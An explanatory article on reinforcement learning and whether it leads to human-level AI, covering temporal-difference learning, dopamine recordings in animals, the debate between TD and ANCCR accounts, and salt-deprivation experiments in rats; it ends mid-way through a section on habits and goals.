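# Reinforcement learning as a route to human-level AI

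## What reinforcement learning is and how the argument for it runs

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. The reward is a single number that the system receives at each moment, higher when things go well and lower, or negative, when they go badly. Nobody shows the system the right action. The idea comes from the psychology of animal learning, and since the 1980s computer scientists have built a large family of algorithms on it. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players in 2016 and 2017, learned partly through RL. The chatbot ChatGPT did too, according to ACM, a professional society for computing, which noted this when it gave its 2024 Turing Award to two founders of the field, Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton.

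Some leading researchers think RL drives much of what animals do and is therefore central to building human-level AI, meaning a system that can learn and do the range of intellectual tasks that people can. Some authors call this artificial general intelligence (AGI). Judging that view requires some vocabulary, most of which can be explained using the example of a dog and an automatic feeder.

### An agent and its rewards

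Suppose the feeder stands in the kitchen with a mat in front of it. Every evening, if the dog sits on the mat, the feeder plays a tone and then drops a biscuit. In RL terms, the dog is the agent, which senses and acts, and the house with its feeder is the environment. At each step the agent is in some state (on the sofa, on the mat, hearing the tone) and takes an action (walk to the mat, sit, wait). It then receives a reward, say 1 for the biscuit and 0 for everything else, and the environment moves to a new state that depends partly on the action and partly on chance. Mathematicians call this arrangement a Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the current state includes everything from the past that helps predict what comes next. Ding's Princeton dissertation, *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), describes the central idea as specifying what the agent should want rather than exactly how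 it should behave.

The agent learns to increase its return, which is the sum of all the rewards still to come, and not just the next one. Usually later rewards count for less. With a discount factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1, the return is

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after it, and so on. Take γ = 0.9. From the sofa, walking to the mat brings 0, sitting until the tone sounds brings 0, and waiting through the tone brings 1, so the return is 0 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 1 = 0.81. Now put a crumb worth 0.3 under the sofa, and suppose that stopping to eat it means missing the feeder. An agent with γ = 0, for which only the next reward counts, takes the crumb. The agent with γ = 0.9 walks past it. (Discounting also has a technical use: it keeps the sum finite when a task never ends.)

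A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses its action in each situation, such as going to the kitchen when on the sofa and sitting when on the mat. A value function estimates the total future reward expected from a situation or an action if the agent follows its policy. Under this policy, the sofa has a value of 0.81, the mat 0.9 and the tone 1. The mat has a high value even though the mat itself gives the dog no food. This is why agents choose by value rather than immediate reward, and why most RL algorithms are essentially methods for estimating values from experience.

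Reinforcement learning poses a dilemma that learning from examples does not: the agent must choose between taking the best action it knows and trying others, which is called exploration. If it never explores, it stops learning about the other actions. A dog that has learned to go to the mat for a reward may never find out that the back door leads to a neighbour with sausages. But an agent that always explores never benefits from what it has learned. A common but crude compromise is to usually take the action that looks best and occasionally take a random one.

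A learner must also work out which of its actions earned a reward. If a dog barks, turns round twice, walks to the kitchen and sits before it gets a biscuit, any of those actions might have earned it. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, called this the credit-assignment problem in 1961. The problem gets harder as the gap between action and reward grows. In checkers, the only reward may come at the end of the game, after dozens of moves that may each have won or lost it.

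### Learning from the error in a prediction

Sutton's main answer to credit assignment was temporal-difference (TD) learning. The agent does not wait for the final outcome. It corrects each estimate one step later, using whatever it has come to expect by then:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

V(s) is the current estimate of the value of state s, s′ is the next state, and r is the reward received on the way there. The learning rate α (alpha) is a fraction that sets the size of each correction, and the arrow means "replace the left side with the right". The quantity in square brackets is the reward prediction error, which is the reward received, plus what the agent now expects, minus what it expected before.

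In a worked example of the rule, the dog is new to the feeder, so V(tone) starts at 0, with α = 0.5 and γ = 1 (no discounting). On the first two evenings, a tone sounds, one unit of reward follows, and the episode ends, so the value of what comes afterwards is 0. On the first evening the error is 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, and V(tone) rises to 0.5. On the second the error is 1 + 0 − 0.5 = 0.5, and V(tone) rises to 0.75. On the third the feeder jams, and no reward follows the tone.

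| Evening | V(tone) before | Reward | Prediction error | V(tone) after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 (no biscuit) | 0.75 | 0 | −0.75 | 0.375 |

If the biscuits had kept coming, the estimate would have gradually approached 1 and the errors would have approached 0. The agent learns nothing from a reward it fully expects. The missing biscuit produces a large negative error because the agent had learned to expect one. Neuroscientists have recorded a similar pattern in brain cells that release dopamine.

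The term γV(s′) lets the rule handle delayed rewards. Suppose V(tone) is 0.75 and a light comes on just before the tone. No reward arrives between the light and the tone, but the error at that step is 0 + 0.75 − 0 = 0.75, so V(light) rises to 0.375. Over many evenings, value spreads backwards in this way from the biscuit to the tone, the light, the mat and the sofa. *A Rewarding Line of Work*, a profile of Barto and Sutton in Communications of the ACM, gives an example from chess, where a rise in the predicted chance of winning after a move counts as an immediate reward for that move.

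Real dogs do something like this. In one of Ivan Pavlov's experiments, an assistant trained a dog to salivate at the sound of a metronome that preceded food. The assistant then showed the dog a black square before the metronome, without giving any food. After ten such pairings, the dog salivated at the square.

An agent has to choose actions as well as predict reward. In the actor–critic design, which Barto, Sutton and Charles Anderson published in 1983, a component called the critic learns values by the TD rule. Another, called the actor, holds the policy and uses the critic's errors to adjust it. An action becomes more likely after a positive error and less likely after a negative one.

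The methods described so far are model-free, meaning that the agent acts on stored values and has no record of what leads to what. A model-based agent learns what each action leads to and chooses by working through the consequences. The two kinds of agent behave differently only when the world changes.

In 1981 Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for sugar pellets, then took the lever away and gave the rats free pellets followed by an injection that caused nausea, until the rats refused the pellets. When the lever came back, disconnected so that it delivered nothing, these rats pressed it less than untreated rats from the start. A purely model-free learner could not do that, because its stored value for pressing would fall only after it had pressed and experienced the bad result. In a follow-up, Adams found that rats trained with 100 rewarded presses pressed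 much less after the nausea, but rats trained with 500 pressed about as much as before. Many researchers conclude that animals use both model-based and model-free learning and shift from planning to habit with practice, though not every psychologist accepts that the rats were planning.

When a house has only a handful of states, a table can store a value for each one. Backgammon has roughly 10²⁰ positions, too many for a table, but a neural network can replace it. The network takes a description of the state as input, outputs a value or a choice of action, and adjusts its weights after each error. Because similar states share weights, what the agent learns in one position carries over to positions it has never seen. RL with many-layered networks is called deep RL.

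In *Reinforcement Learning*, a first-person history, Barto (2019) recalls the surprise when Gerald Tesauro's program TD-Gammon learned backgammon this way in the early 1990s and played nearly as well as the strongest grandmasters. By a rough calculation, the standard exact method would have needed more than 1,000 years on the fastest computers of the day for a single sweep through all the positions. TD-Gammon avoided this by learning only from the positions that came up in more than a million games against itself.

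Mathematicians have proved that TD learning converges to the correct values when those values are stored in a table, the policy is fixed, and the learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace. Deep networks have no such general guarantee, and a network that learns something new can overwrite what it learned earlier.

### Grading against copying

Most machine learning works differently from reinforcement learning, but people easily confuse the two because both involve "errors". In imitation learning, engineers train a system to copy recorded human behaviour. The data contain a right answer for each situation, and the error measures how far the system's output is from that answer. A reward only grades what the system did, without giving the right answer. Barto compares it to a film critic, who can dislike a film without knowing what would have made it better. The critic could even judge the film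 without seeing it, by its effect on other viewers. Similarly, a coach can judge a throw without knowing which nerve cells produced it.

So RL needs no demonstrator and can find behaviour that nobody demonstrated. But it learns slowly, because one number per attempt carries much less information than a full correct answer. Barto concedes that RL's reputation for slowness was well deserved.

Pretraining means training a large model to predict text or other recorded data before any training on reward. It is a form of copying, since the next word in the record serves as the right answer. In practice, engineers combine the methods. ACM describes ChatGPT's training as having two phases, with RL from human feedback as the second. Ding sees a general opportunity in this combination, because an agent that starts with broad knowledge from pretraining can explore more sensibly than one that starts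 with none. That is probably right, but it makes successes harder to interpret. When a system has learned from a huge record of human behaviour before practising for reward, we can't tell from its final skill alone how much the practice contributed.

### From puzzle boxes to the Turing Award

In the 1890s the American psychologist Edward Thorndike shut hungry cats in boxes that opened when the cat pulled a loop or pressed a platform. At first the cats clawed at everything. Over repeated trials their escape times fell, in some cases from 300 seconds to 6 or 7. Thorndike generalised this finding in his "law of effect". In its 1911 form, the law holds that when satisfaction follows a response, the animal connects the response more firmly with the situation and so becomes more likely to repeat it. Discomfort has the opposite effect. Psychologists have disputed and amended the law ever since,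 but it contains the two ingredients of an RL algorithm, a search among actions and a memory of which action worked in which situation.

Computer scientists took up the idea early. Alan Turing sketched a "pleasure-pain system" for a machine in 1948. In 1954 Belmont Farley and Wesley Clark simulated trial-and-error learning in a small neural network on a digital computer. By 1959 Arthur Samuel had a checkers program that improved by playing itself. It adjusted its score for a position to be closer to the score of positions later in the game, which is very nearly TD learning.

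Research on trial-and-error learning then became less common. According to Barto, this was because many researchers believed they were studying trial and error when they were studying the correction of errors against known answers. Farley and Clark themselves had turned to classifying patterns by 1955.

The revival began with A. Harry Klopf, a physiologist working for the US Air Force, who hypothesized that individual neurons seek a local version of pleasure and avoid a local version of pain. Sutton, then a psychology student at Stanford, had been reading everything in the library on machine learning and found mostly pattern recognition. "I knew from psychology that animals do very different things," Sutton told Communications of the ACM. "They do things to get rewards." Klopf was the only author Sutton found who wrote about that. In 1978 Sutton joined Barto at the University of Massachusetts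 Amherst, on a project set up to evaluate Klopf's ideas.

TD learning grew out of that work, partly as a model of Pavlovian conditioning. Barto was most surprised by its connections to other research. The rule refined Samuel's method, and both were closely related to dynamic programming, a technique for planning sequences of decisions that the mathematician Richard Bellman had named in 1953. Samuel and Bellman seem never to have cited each other. In 1989 Chris Watkins combined these ideas in an algorithm called Q-learning, which learns a value for each action in each state.

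ACM gave Barto and Sutton the 2024 Turing Award for the "conceptual and algorithmic foundations" of reinforcement learning, and named TD learning as their most important contribution. The prize was $1 million. ACM announced the award on 5 March 2025, according to the University of Alberta's *Rich Sutton receives the 2024 ACM A.M. Turing Award* (2025).

### The argument in three steps

Sutton's institute in Edmonton, Amii, describes RL as "an approach to artificial and natural intelligence". The "and" in that phrase carries an argument, which runs roughly as follows:

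1. RL algorithms capture how animals learn what to pursue.
2. Learning of this kind is the core of intelligence, or at least a necessary part of it.
3. So building human-level AI runs through RL.

Step 2 can be read as either of two claims. On the strong reading, RL is sufficient. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton, 2021) proposes that a powerful enough agent, given a reward and a rich enough environment, will learn perception, language and the rest of intelligence because they help it get more reward. On the weak reading, RL is one of several necessary parts, which might also include pretraining or built-in structure. Sutton's remark to Communications of the ACM that RL will play an important role in artificial general intelligence commits him only to the weak reading. Ding's description of reward-based adaptation as "a fundamental mechanism for intelligent behaviour" fits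 either reading.

Which evidence supports the argument depends on the reading. A language model that learns first from text and then from reward fits the weak reading but gives little support to the strong one, because so much of what it knows did not come from reward.

Evidence for the claim about animals has to concern particular algorithms, because RL is the name of a problem (get the most reward) as well as a set of methods for solving it, and almost any purposeful behaviour can be described after the fact as maximising some reward. A prediction made in advance is much stronger evidence, and Sutton and Barto's TD model made one about an effect called blocking. A rabbit that has learned that a tone is followed by a puff of air to the eye learns almost nothing about a light that experimenters later add to the tone, because the puff is no longer surprising. The model implied that blocking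 should fail if the added signal began earlier than the old one, which nobody had observed. Kehoe, Schreurs and Graham tested this prediction on rabbits in 1987 and confirmed it. This result supports TD learning as an account of how animals predict, but does not yet show what they want or why. If animals changed what they pursued with no chance to learn from new rewards, that would count against the simple model-free version.

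The claim about intelligence needs evidence that intelligence depends on reward learning. An agent that began with little besides a reward and acquired a wide range of abilities would be good evidence for the strong reading. An agent's failure to do this would prove less, because a defender could always say that it needed more experience or a richer environment. The weak reading is easier to refute in principle, since a system with the full range of human abilities and no reward learning anywhere in its history would be a counterexample.

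Animals complicate the argument. A gazelle calf can run half an hour after birth, which leaves little time for trial and error, so evolution must have supplied most of that skill. RL is compatible with inborn knowledge, and designers can build plenty of it into an agent. But the more of an animal's competence is inborn, the less of it reward learning can explain.

Step 3 follows from the other two only if machines need what animals need, and perhaps they don't. Human writing already holds the results of a great deal of trial and error, and a machine might get far by copying them. RL might also be the best engineering route to human-level AI even if no brain had ever used it. Only working systems can settle this. It matters how much experience a system needed and who supplied the demonstrations, the simulator and the reward. It also matters whether the skill survives a change of conditions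 and whether the system keeps learning once people put it to use. A program that masters one game after millions of rounds in a perfect simulator shows that RL can produce expertise. A household robot that learned new chores from its own mistakes, without losing the old ones, would be much stronger evidence for step 3.

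## Dopamine recordings as evidence that brains use reinforcement learning

Dopamine is a chemical messenger that cells in the midbrain release into regions involved in motivation and action. By the 1990s researchers had good reasons to connect it with reward. Cocaine and amphetamine prolong its effects, rats press bars to stimulate dopamine pathways through an implanted electrode, and animals given drugs that block its receptors learn more slowly to press a bar for food. But these findings didn't show what the cells compute. Recordings of single dopamine cells in monkeys later persuaded many neuroscientists that brains run something like temporal-difference (TD) learning. *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) compared those recordings with the TD algorithm moment by moment.

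### The burst that moved

In one task, a monkey received a drop of fruit juice for touching a lever after a small light came on. Before training, most of the monkey's dopamine cells fired a short burst just after the juice arrived. After several days of training, the monkey reached for the lever as soon as it saw the light, and the cells now fired at the light and no longer responded to the juice. If the monkey made a mistake and got no juice, the cells' firing dropped below its resting rate at exactly the time the juice would have come. This drop came more than a second after the light, with no signal in between to mark the time.

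If the juice is worth 1 and there is no discounting, the prediction errors in the TD rule (TD errors for short) come out like this:

| Moment | Reward | Expected now | Expected before | TD error | Dopamine cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juice, before training | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Burst |
| Light, after training | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Burst |
| Juice, after training | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | No change |
| Juice missing, after training | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | Dip |

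The match is striking because simpler explanations each fail on at least one row. If the cells responded to reward itself, they would have kept firing at the juice once the light predicted it, and if they responded to any surprise, they would have fired when the juice failed to come. The light sets off a burst because nothing predicts it, so the expectation of juice jumps from 0 to 1 when the light appears. In a related experiment, juice that came half a second early or late also set off a burst, but firing dipped at the usual time only when the juice was late.

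Between 55% and 80% of the cells responded in this way, and they responded alike to apple and to juice. A puff of air to the hand or a drop of salt water in the mouth did not set them off. So the signal looked like a single number broadcast to much of the brain, as TD learning requires. Schultz and colleagues saw the drawback: an animal guided by that number alone might learn to approach food when it was actually thirsty. (Whether dopamine also makes an animal want a reward, apart from teaching it what to expect, is a separate dispute.)

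To make the dip occur at the right time, they also had to build a kind of clock into their model. Each moment after the light had its own signal and its own adjustable weight, so the model could learn when the juice was due. They conceded that neuroscientists knew virtually nothing about how a brain represents a stimulus over such a period. Much of the later argument about dopamine concerns the assumption that each moment has its own signal.

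Montague recalled that journals rejected an earlier paper on the idea seven times before one published it in 1996, according to the Cognitive Neuroscience Society. The idea then became the standard account.

### Optimists, pessimists and errors without value

In the 1997 model, dopamine trains the brain to predict the average reward. A cue that always brings 2 drops of juice and a cue that brings either 0 or 4 with equal chance have the same average, though an animal might well want to treat them differently. AI researchers developed a method called distributional reinforcement learning to capture the difference. It uses many value estimates, which respond unequally to good and bad surprises. For the cue that brings 0 or 4 drops, an estimate that moves three times as far after a positive error as after an equally large negative one settles at 3, while one with the opposite bias settles at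 1. Together, many such estimates describe the whole range of likely rewards. The method has at least doubled performance in some deep learning systems.

Dabney, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2020), in *A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning*, looked for the same thing in the dopamine cells of mice. In one task, the mice received one of seven amounts of liquid at random, from 0.1 to 20 microlitres. If every cell used the same average, they should all switch from a dip to a burst at the same amount. Instead, some cells fired a burst at fairly small rewards, while others dipped until the reward was large. The cells with higher switching points also tended to respond more strongly to positive errors than to negative ones, as the theory requires. *Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex* extends the finding to single cells in the anterior cingulate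 cortex of primates. The finding is better evidence than another match to old data would be, because an algorithm built for machines led researchers to a pattern in the brain that they had not looked for before.

Dopamine cells also seem to differ in how steeply they discount future rewards. *Temporal-Difference Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Representations* (Kurth-Nelson and Redish, 2009) proposed a TD model made of many small agents, each with its own discount factor. An agent with a factor of 0.9 per second values a reward five seconds away at 59% of what it would be worth immediately, while an agent with a factor of 0.5 values it at only 3%. *Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain* (Masset et al., 2025) reported such differences among dopamine cells in mice. A cell's discount factor in one task correlated with its factor in another, which suggests that the factor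 is a property of the cell rather than the task.

Other dopamine signals fit the standard account less well. In *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal* (2025), Francesca Greenstreet and colleagues trained mice to respond to different sounds with different movements. The dopamine signal in the tail of the striatum tracked how unexpected a movement was, not how much reward it was expected to bring. It strengthened whatever the mouse repeatedly did after a given sound. Their modelling suggests that mice cannot learn which actions are rewarded from such a signal alone, but that it can turn those actions into stable habits once the mice have learned them through ordinary reward learning.

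Recordings alone can't show what a signal does, so the experiments in *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* artificially activated dopamine cells while rats were learning. The rats learned which event followed which cue, even when neither had any value. The cues did not become valuable, although they should have if dopamine simply added value to whatever came before it. This learning looks more like building a model of the world than storing values, which counts against a purely model-free account of dopamine.

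### Mice that learned by the clock

A more basic challenge concerns how fast animals learn. In *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026) tested the intuitive assumption that more pairings of a cue with a reward, in the same amount of time, produce more learning. Thirsty mice heard a quarter-second tone and then received a drop of sugar water. The next tone came about 60 seconds later for 19 mice and about 600 seconds later for another 19. All of them trained for about an hour a day, so the 60-second group got 50 pairings a day and the 600-second group got 6. The researchers counted a mouse as having learned once it began to lick at the tone, before the sugar water came.

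Mice given widely spaced pairings learned after 8.8 pairings on average, while mice given closely spaced pairings needed 94. Both groups took nearly the same total time, around an hour and a half of training, so nine in ten of the closely spaced pairings had apparently added nothing. The dopamine response to the tone appeared after 3.6 widely spaced pairings or 36 closely spaced ones. Mice that waited 30 seconds between pairings needed 176 pairings and mice that waited 300 seconds needed 16.7, so lengthening the wait by some factor cut the number of pairings needed by about the same factor. This rule did not hold for a wait of an hour, when it predicted learning in 1.3 pairings but the mice took 3.6.

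Burke and colleagues tested the main alternative explanations for why mice learned in fewer pairings when rewards were widely spaced. A few rewards a day might be more exciting than fifty, or sleep might help. But mice that got only six pairings a day, 60 seconds apart, still learned slowly. They also learned slowly when they stayed in the apparatus for another 55 minutes afterwards, so the extra time there without reward did not explain the faster learning. Playing other tones during the long waits between rewards did not slow learning. Free chocolate milk during the waits slowed it only a little, to 12 pairings, which suggests that the time between rewards of the same kind matters most.

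The oddest result came from mice that heard the tone every 60 seconds but got sugar water only half the time, which doubled the time between rewards. They learned after 45 rewards, about half as many as mice that were rewarded every time, so both groups needed about the same number of tones.

This is hard for TD learning to explain because its learning rate, α, is a free parameter. With α = 0.02, an estimate that starts at 0 takes about 34 pairings to get halfway to the true value. With α = 0.2, it takes about 3. A modeller can therefore fit either group of mice by choosing α, but the TD rule doesn't explain why α should be ten times larger when rewards are ten times rarer.

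TD models can explain some effect of spacing. If the animal also assigns value to the wait between pairings, a longer wait has a lower value, so the tone causes a bigger jump in expectation. Burke and colleagues tried such a model with many settings but could not reproduce the tenfold difference.

Burke and colleagues also found that the dip in dopamine after a missing reward emerged later than standard TD learning predicts. In that model, a missing reward should produce a negative prediction error as soon as the tone has acquired value. But in mice rewarded half the time, the dopamine response to the tone emerged after about 25 unrewarded trials, and the dip only after about 107. Burke and colleagues grant that a modified TD model, in which animals learn that a reward is coming before they learn when, might account for the delay.

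### Learning backwards from the reward

*Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations* (Jeong, Taylor and colleagues, 2022) proposed a rival account in which animals learn by working backwards from rewards. Its algorithm is called ANCCR (pronounced "anchor"), short for adjusted net contingency for causal relations. When something important happens, such as getting a drink, the animal searches its memory for what came before. If a tone preceded the drink more often than chance would explain, the animal treats the tone as a likely cause. This is easier than predicting forwards from every sight and sound, since most of them lead to nothing.

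To act, though, the animal needs to know how likely a drink is after a tone. Bayes' rule converts one probability into the other:

P(reward | tone) = P(tone | reward) × P(reward) / P(tone)

Suppose a mouse hears 100 tones and gets 10 drinks, each after a tone. Looking back from a drink, the probability that a tone came before it, P(tone | reward), is 1. Drinks are a tenth as common as tones, so the probability of a drink after a tone is 1 × 0.1 = 0.1.

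The effect of spacing follows from the two parts of this calculation. The mouse updates its estimates of the overall rates of tones and rewards continuously, but updates P(tone | reward) only when a reward arrives. For the calculation to make sense, both parts have to cover the same stretch of the past. If that stretch is an hour, each reward should shift the estimate of P(tone | reward) by roughly a sixtieth when the hour contains 60 rewards, and by roughly a sixth when it contains 6. Learning per reward is then proportional to the time between rewards, as Burke and colleagues found. In this account, dopamine marks an event as worth explaining and so controls whether the animal learns from it.

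The two accounts agree on most classic experiments, including blocking and the effects of reward size, so Jeong and colleagues tested cases where their predictions differ. In one test, mice that had never tasted sugar water in the laboratory received drops at random, 12 seconds apart on average. The prediction error should have been largest for the first drops, which were the least expected, and then fallen slightly. Instead, the dopamine response grew in every mouse, although all of them licked eagerly from the first drop. In another test, they lengthened the delay between a tone and its reward from 3 seconds to 9. Discounting should have weakened the dopamine response to the tone, but the response hardly changed.

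ANCCR also led to a prediction about dopamine ramps. Sometimes dopamine climbs steadily as an animal approaches a reward. This is puzzling if dopamine is a prediction error, because a climb that happens every time is predictable. Defenders of TD learning have attributed ramps to uncertainty about position, memory lapses, or errors in how the brain represents its situation. Others think ramps reflect value and motivate the animal. According to ANCCR, memory for recent events should be shorter when events happen close together, and ramps should appear only then.

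In *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales*, Floeder, Jeong and colleagues (2025) tested this with an eight-second tone followed by sugar water. Ramps appeared only when the tone changed pitch as the reward approached and the average gap between trials was 8 seconds rather than 55. When the gap changed, the ramps appeared or disappeared within a day. Mice running down a virtual corridor also showed ramps only with short gaps. These results are a success for ANCCR, which predicted them in advance. They rule out some TD explanations but not all, because a TD model in which uncertainty or memory depends on the gap might produce the same pattern.

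### The defence of TD learning

Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025) give the best reply so far in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*. They trained mice to expect water 75% of the time after one smell, odour A, and never after another, odour B. Then they gave some mice extra water without warning, and others extra water after a new smell, odour C. The mice that got water without warning licked less at odour A, and their dopamine response to that odour fell. In the mice that got the extra water after odour C, licking at odour A held steady and the dopamine response fell much less.

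That difference is hard to explain with a model that learns by looking backwards from rewards. Odour A came before only half of all the water in both groups, so such a model should predict an equal loss of confidence in it. Qian and colleagues simulated ANCCR with 21,000 combinations of settings, and none reproduced the observed pattern. A common forward-looking measure, the chance of water with odour A minus the chance without it, also fails, because it dropped from 0.75 to 0.25 in both groups.

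TD learning can explain the result if it is given the right description of what the mouse believes between trials. If free water may arrive at any moment, waiting already has value, so odour A raises the mouse's expectation less. If extra water comes only after odour C, waiting has less value, because there is always a further delay before the water. The best-fitting version has two waiting states, early and late, and the mouse grows steadily more confident that it is in the late one. This is a belief-state model, in which value depends on how probable each possible state seems.

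But a TD model's predictions depend on the choice of states. A model with no states between trials predicts no change, and one with a perfect clock predicts a similar drop in both groups. Qian and colleagues partly addressed this concern by training small neural networks on the TD error alone, with only the smells and the water as input. The networks developed internal states much like the ones the researchers had designed by hand. A commentary in the same journal, *What dopamine teaches depends on what the brain believes* (2025), interpreted the study as reaffirming the TD account. The Transmitter's *Reward learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit* reports that Naoshige Uchida, whose Harvard laboratory took part in the study, has since presented mouse data suggesting that a circuit of just two cell types is central to computing the error.

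In the belief-state model, unannounced water leaves the value of odour A unchanged and shrinks only the jump to that value, yet the mice licked less, so licking can't simply follow value. *Phasic dopamine drives conditioned responding beyond its role in learning* makes this point and finds that licking in such experiments varies with the dopamine response instead. That may be right, but it leaves a difficulty for the defence, since Qian and colleagues had preferred the belief-state model partly because licking between trials matched its values.

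In a reply to Qian's experiment, *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning*, Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues (2026) argue that mice lump similar cues together. If so, water after odour C still follows a smell and partly protects the link between odour A and water, while water given without a cue weakens that link. They point out that the mice in Qian's experiment learned about odour C unusually fast, as expected if they had generalised from odour A.

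The researchers also ran a new test. Mice learned that two tones, A and B, each brought sugar water half the time. Some mice then heard A alone, without reward, until they stopped licking. Other mice heard A without reward in trials mixed with B trials, which still brought rewards. In ANCCR, only a reward that arrives without A can erase the memory of A, because the animal updates that memory only at rewards. When A began to bring rewards again, mice that had heard A alone relearned it within a few trials. Mice that had kept getting rewards after B took about as long to relearn A as they had to learn it the first time, and 40% never relearned it. When the researchers suppressed dopamine cells during B's rewards, the memory of A survived. The type of network that Qian and colleagues had used did not reproduce the difference between the groups.

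Each theory can now explain the other's best experiment with an added assumption. ANCCR needs generalisation between cues, and TD learning needs a learning rate that grows with the time between rewards. When Burke and colleagues added such a learning rate, their TD model fitted behaviour almost as well as ANCCR but still missed features of the dopamine response. Their objection that this learning rate has no basis in TD theory is fair, but it also applies to some extent to ANCCR's generalisation.

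The experiments are also only partly comparable, because Qian and colleagues modelled what mice do once they have learned, while Burke and colleagues measured how fast they learn. Burke and colleagues tested an older type of TD model, which Qian and colleagues had also found inadequate, and did not test the belief-state model. Vijay Namboodiri's laboratory at the University of California, San Francisco, proposed ANCCR and also ran the spacing, ramp and memory-erasure experiments, so replication elsewhere would be very useful. For now, there is strong evidence that dopamine often behaves like a prediction error, but the evidence that brains learn by the TD rule as usually written is weaker than it looked ten years ago.

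### If brains use a different rule

If ANCCR or something like it is right, the first step of the argument for RL, that its algorithms capture how animals learn what to pursue, would need rewording. Rewards would still drive learning, since the stored link between cue and reward changes only when a reward arrives. But evolution and computer scientists would not have arrived at the same algorithm, and the idea that they had is much of what made the dopamine recordings impressive. Animals would still show that a reward-driven learner can behave flexibly, but they would no longer be evidence for TD learning in particular as a route to human-level AI.

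The engineering case for TD learning doesn't depend on how dopamine works, because TD-Gammon played backgammon well regardless. TD learning may also be closer to causal learning than the dispute suggests. As Qian and colleagues point out, many AI systems choose actions by their "advantage", which is how much better an action is than what the agent would otherwise expect, and the average TD error approximates it. In a simple world where the agent can see everything relevant, the advantage is the causal effect of the action, so a forward-looking learner can also discover causes.

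It isn't clear that engineers should copy the mice. Mice whose rewards were widely spaced learned more from each reward but took just as long overall. That suits an animal, which can't make events happen faster. A program in a simulator can play years' worth of rounds in a day, and TD learning lets it benefit from every round, whereas under the mouse rule most of the extra rounds would be wasted. The rule looks more useful for a robot working in a real house, where rewards are rare and the robot has to learn a lot from each one. Even there it might not be enough, since Burke and colleagues suspect that skills requiring fine discrimination or precise movement still need repetition.

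## Salt-deprived rats and the part of motivation that learned value leaves out

Rats at the University of Michigan eagerly approached a cue that had only ever been followed by something disgusting. In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, Robinson and Berridge (2013) changed the rats' need for salt and gave them no chance to learn anything new about the cue. The result challenges both sides in the dispute over dopamine, because both explain an animal's interest in a cue by what followed it in the past.

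### The lever that attracted overnight

Twelve rats learned about metal levers that slid out of the walls of a chamber, each with its own sound. After one lever appeared, a tube squirted sugar solution into the rat's mouth. After another, it squirted a salt solution three times as strong as seawater, which rats find disgusting. A third lever predicted nothing. The rats soon began nibbling the sugar lever. They turned away from the salt lever and sometimes pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

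After at least 50 pairings, the researchers injected the rats with two drugs that mimic the brain signals of severe salt deficiency, a state these rats had never been in. The next day the levers appeared without any solution. The first time the salt lever came out, the rats approached it and began sniffing and nibbling it within seconds. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. They treated the sugar lever and the third lever as before, so the drugs had not simply made them more excitable or fonder of levers.

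The rats didn't taste the salt again until later that day. They now reacted to it with pleasure, but they approached the lever no more eagerly than before tasting it. Five days later, when their salt balance was normal, the lever no longer attracted them and partly repelled them again.

The experiment used only twelve rats, but the effect was large and earlier experiments point the same way. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (2009) describes salt-deficient rats that drank an unsalted bitter or sour liquid because it had once been mixed with salt. The Michigan experiment also showed a reversal from strong disgust. Robinson and Berridge concede that the sugar lever may have helped by teaching the rats that a lever can be attractive.

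### Why a stored value predicts avoidance

A model-free learner, which acts on stored values, should have kept away from the lever. Suppose the salt is worth −1, the learning rate is 0.1 and the lever's value starts at 0. The TD rule moves the value a tenth of the way towards −1 at each pairing, so after 50 pairings it is about −0.995. Overnight the rat sees no lever and tastes no salt, so there is no prediction error and the value is still about −0.995 the next morning.

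If the rat saw the lever without getting salt, each trial would be better than expected, and after ten trials the lever's value would rise from −0.995 to about −0.35. These trials can't raise the value above 0, so the rat could stop avoiding the lever but could not become attracted to it until salt arrived and tasted good. If salt is now worth +1 and the value starts at −0.995, it turns positive only at the seventh tasting. A higher learning rate would reduce that number, but the rat would always need at least one tasting, whereas the real rats needed none.

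Treating "lever while short of salt" as a separate state would not explain the rats' behaviour. The rats had never been in that state, so its stored value would still be 0 and they should have been indifferent to the lever. If they had generalised from the familiar state, they should have stayed away.

A stored value records how bad the outcome was but not what it was. The rats must have remembered that this lever signaled salt, because they preferred it when they were short of salt.

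### Habits and goals

The experiments in which Adams and Dickinson made sugar pellets nauseating to rats use similar logic, but they lower the value of an outcome instead of raising it, a method psychologists call outcome devaluation. The lever must deliver nothing during the test, because otherwise a model-free learner would also discover the change from the pellets it received and press less. An animal that presses less from the start must be acting on what it expects to get, which psychologists call goal-directed action, while one that presses as much as before is acting from habit.

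Habits tend to appear after long practice, as in the rats that had made 500 rewarded presses rather than 100. A common explanation, described in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning* (Dayan and Berridge, 2014), is that the brain either plans with a model of the world or uses stored values, depending on which is more certain at the time. A model is useful after a few trials, but planning with it is laborious and error-prone. Stored values take many trials to become accurate, but can then be used immediately.

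This test may make a rat seem to be acting from habit when it is not. Dayan and Berridge suggest that a heavily trained rat may still expect an outcome but remember it only vaguely, as tasty food rather than as this particular pellet. Making the pellet nauseating would then leave the expectation intact, so the rat would keep responding.

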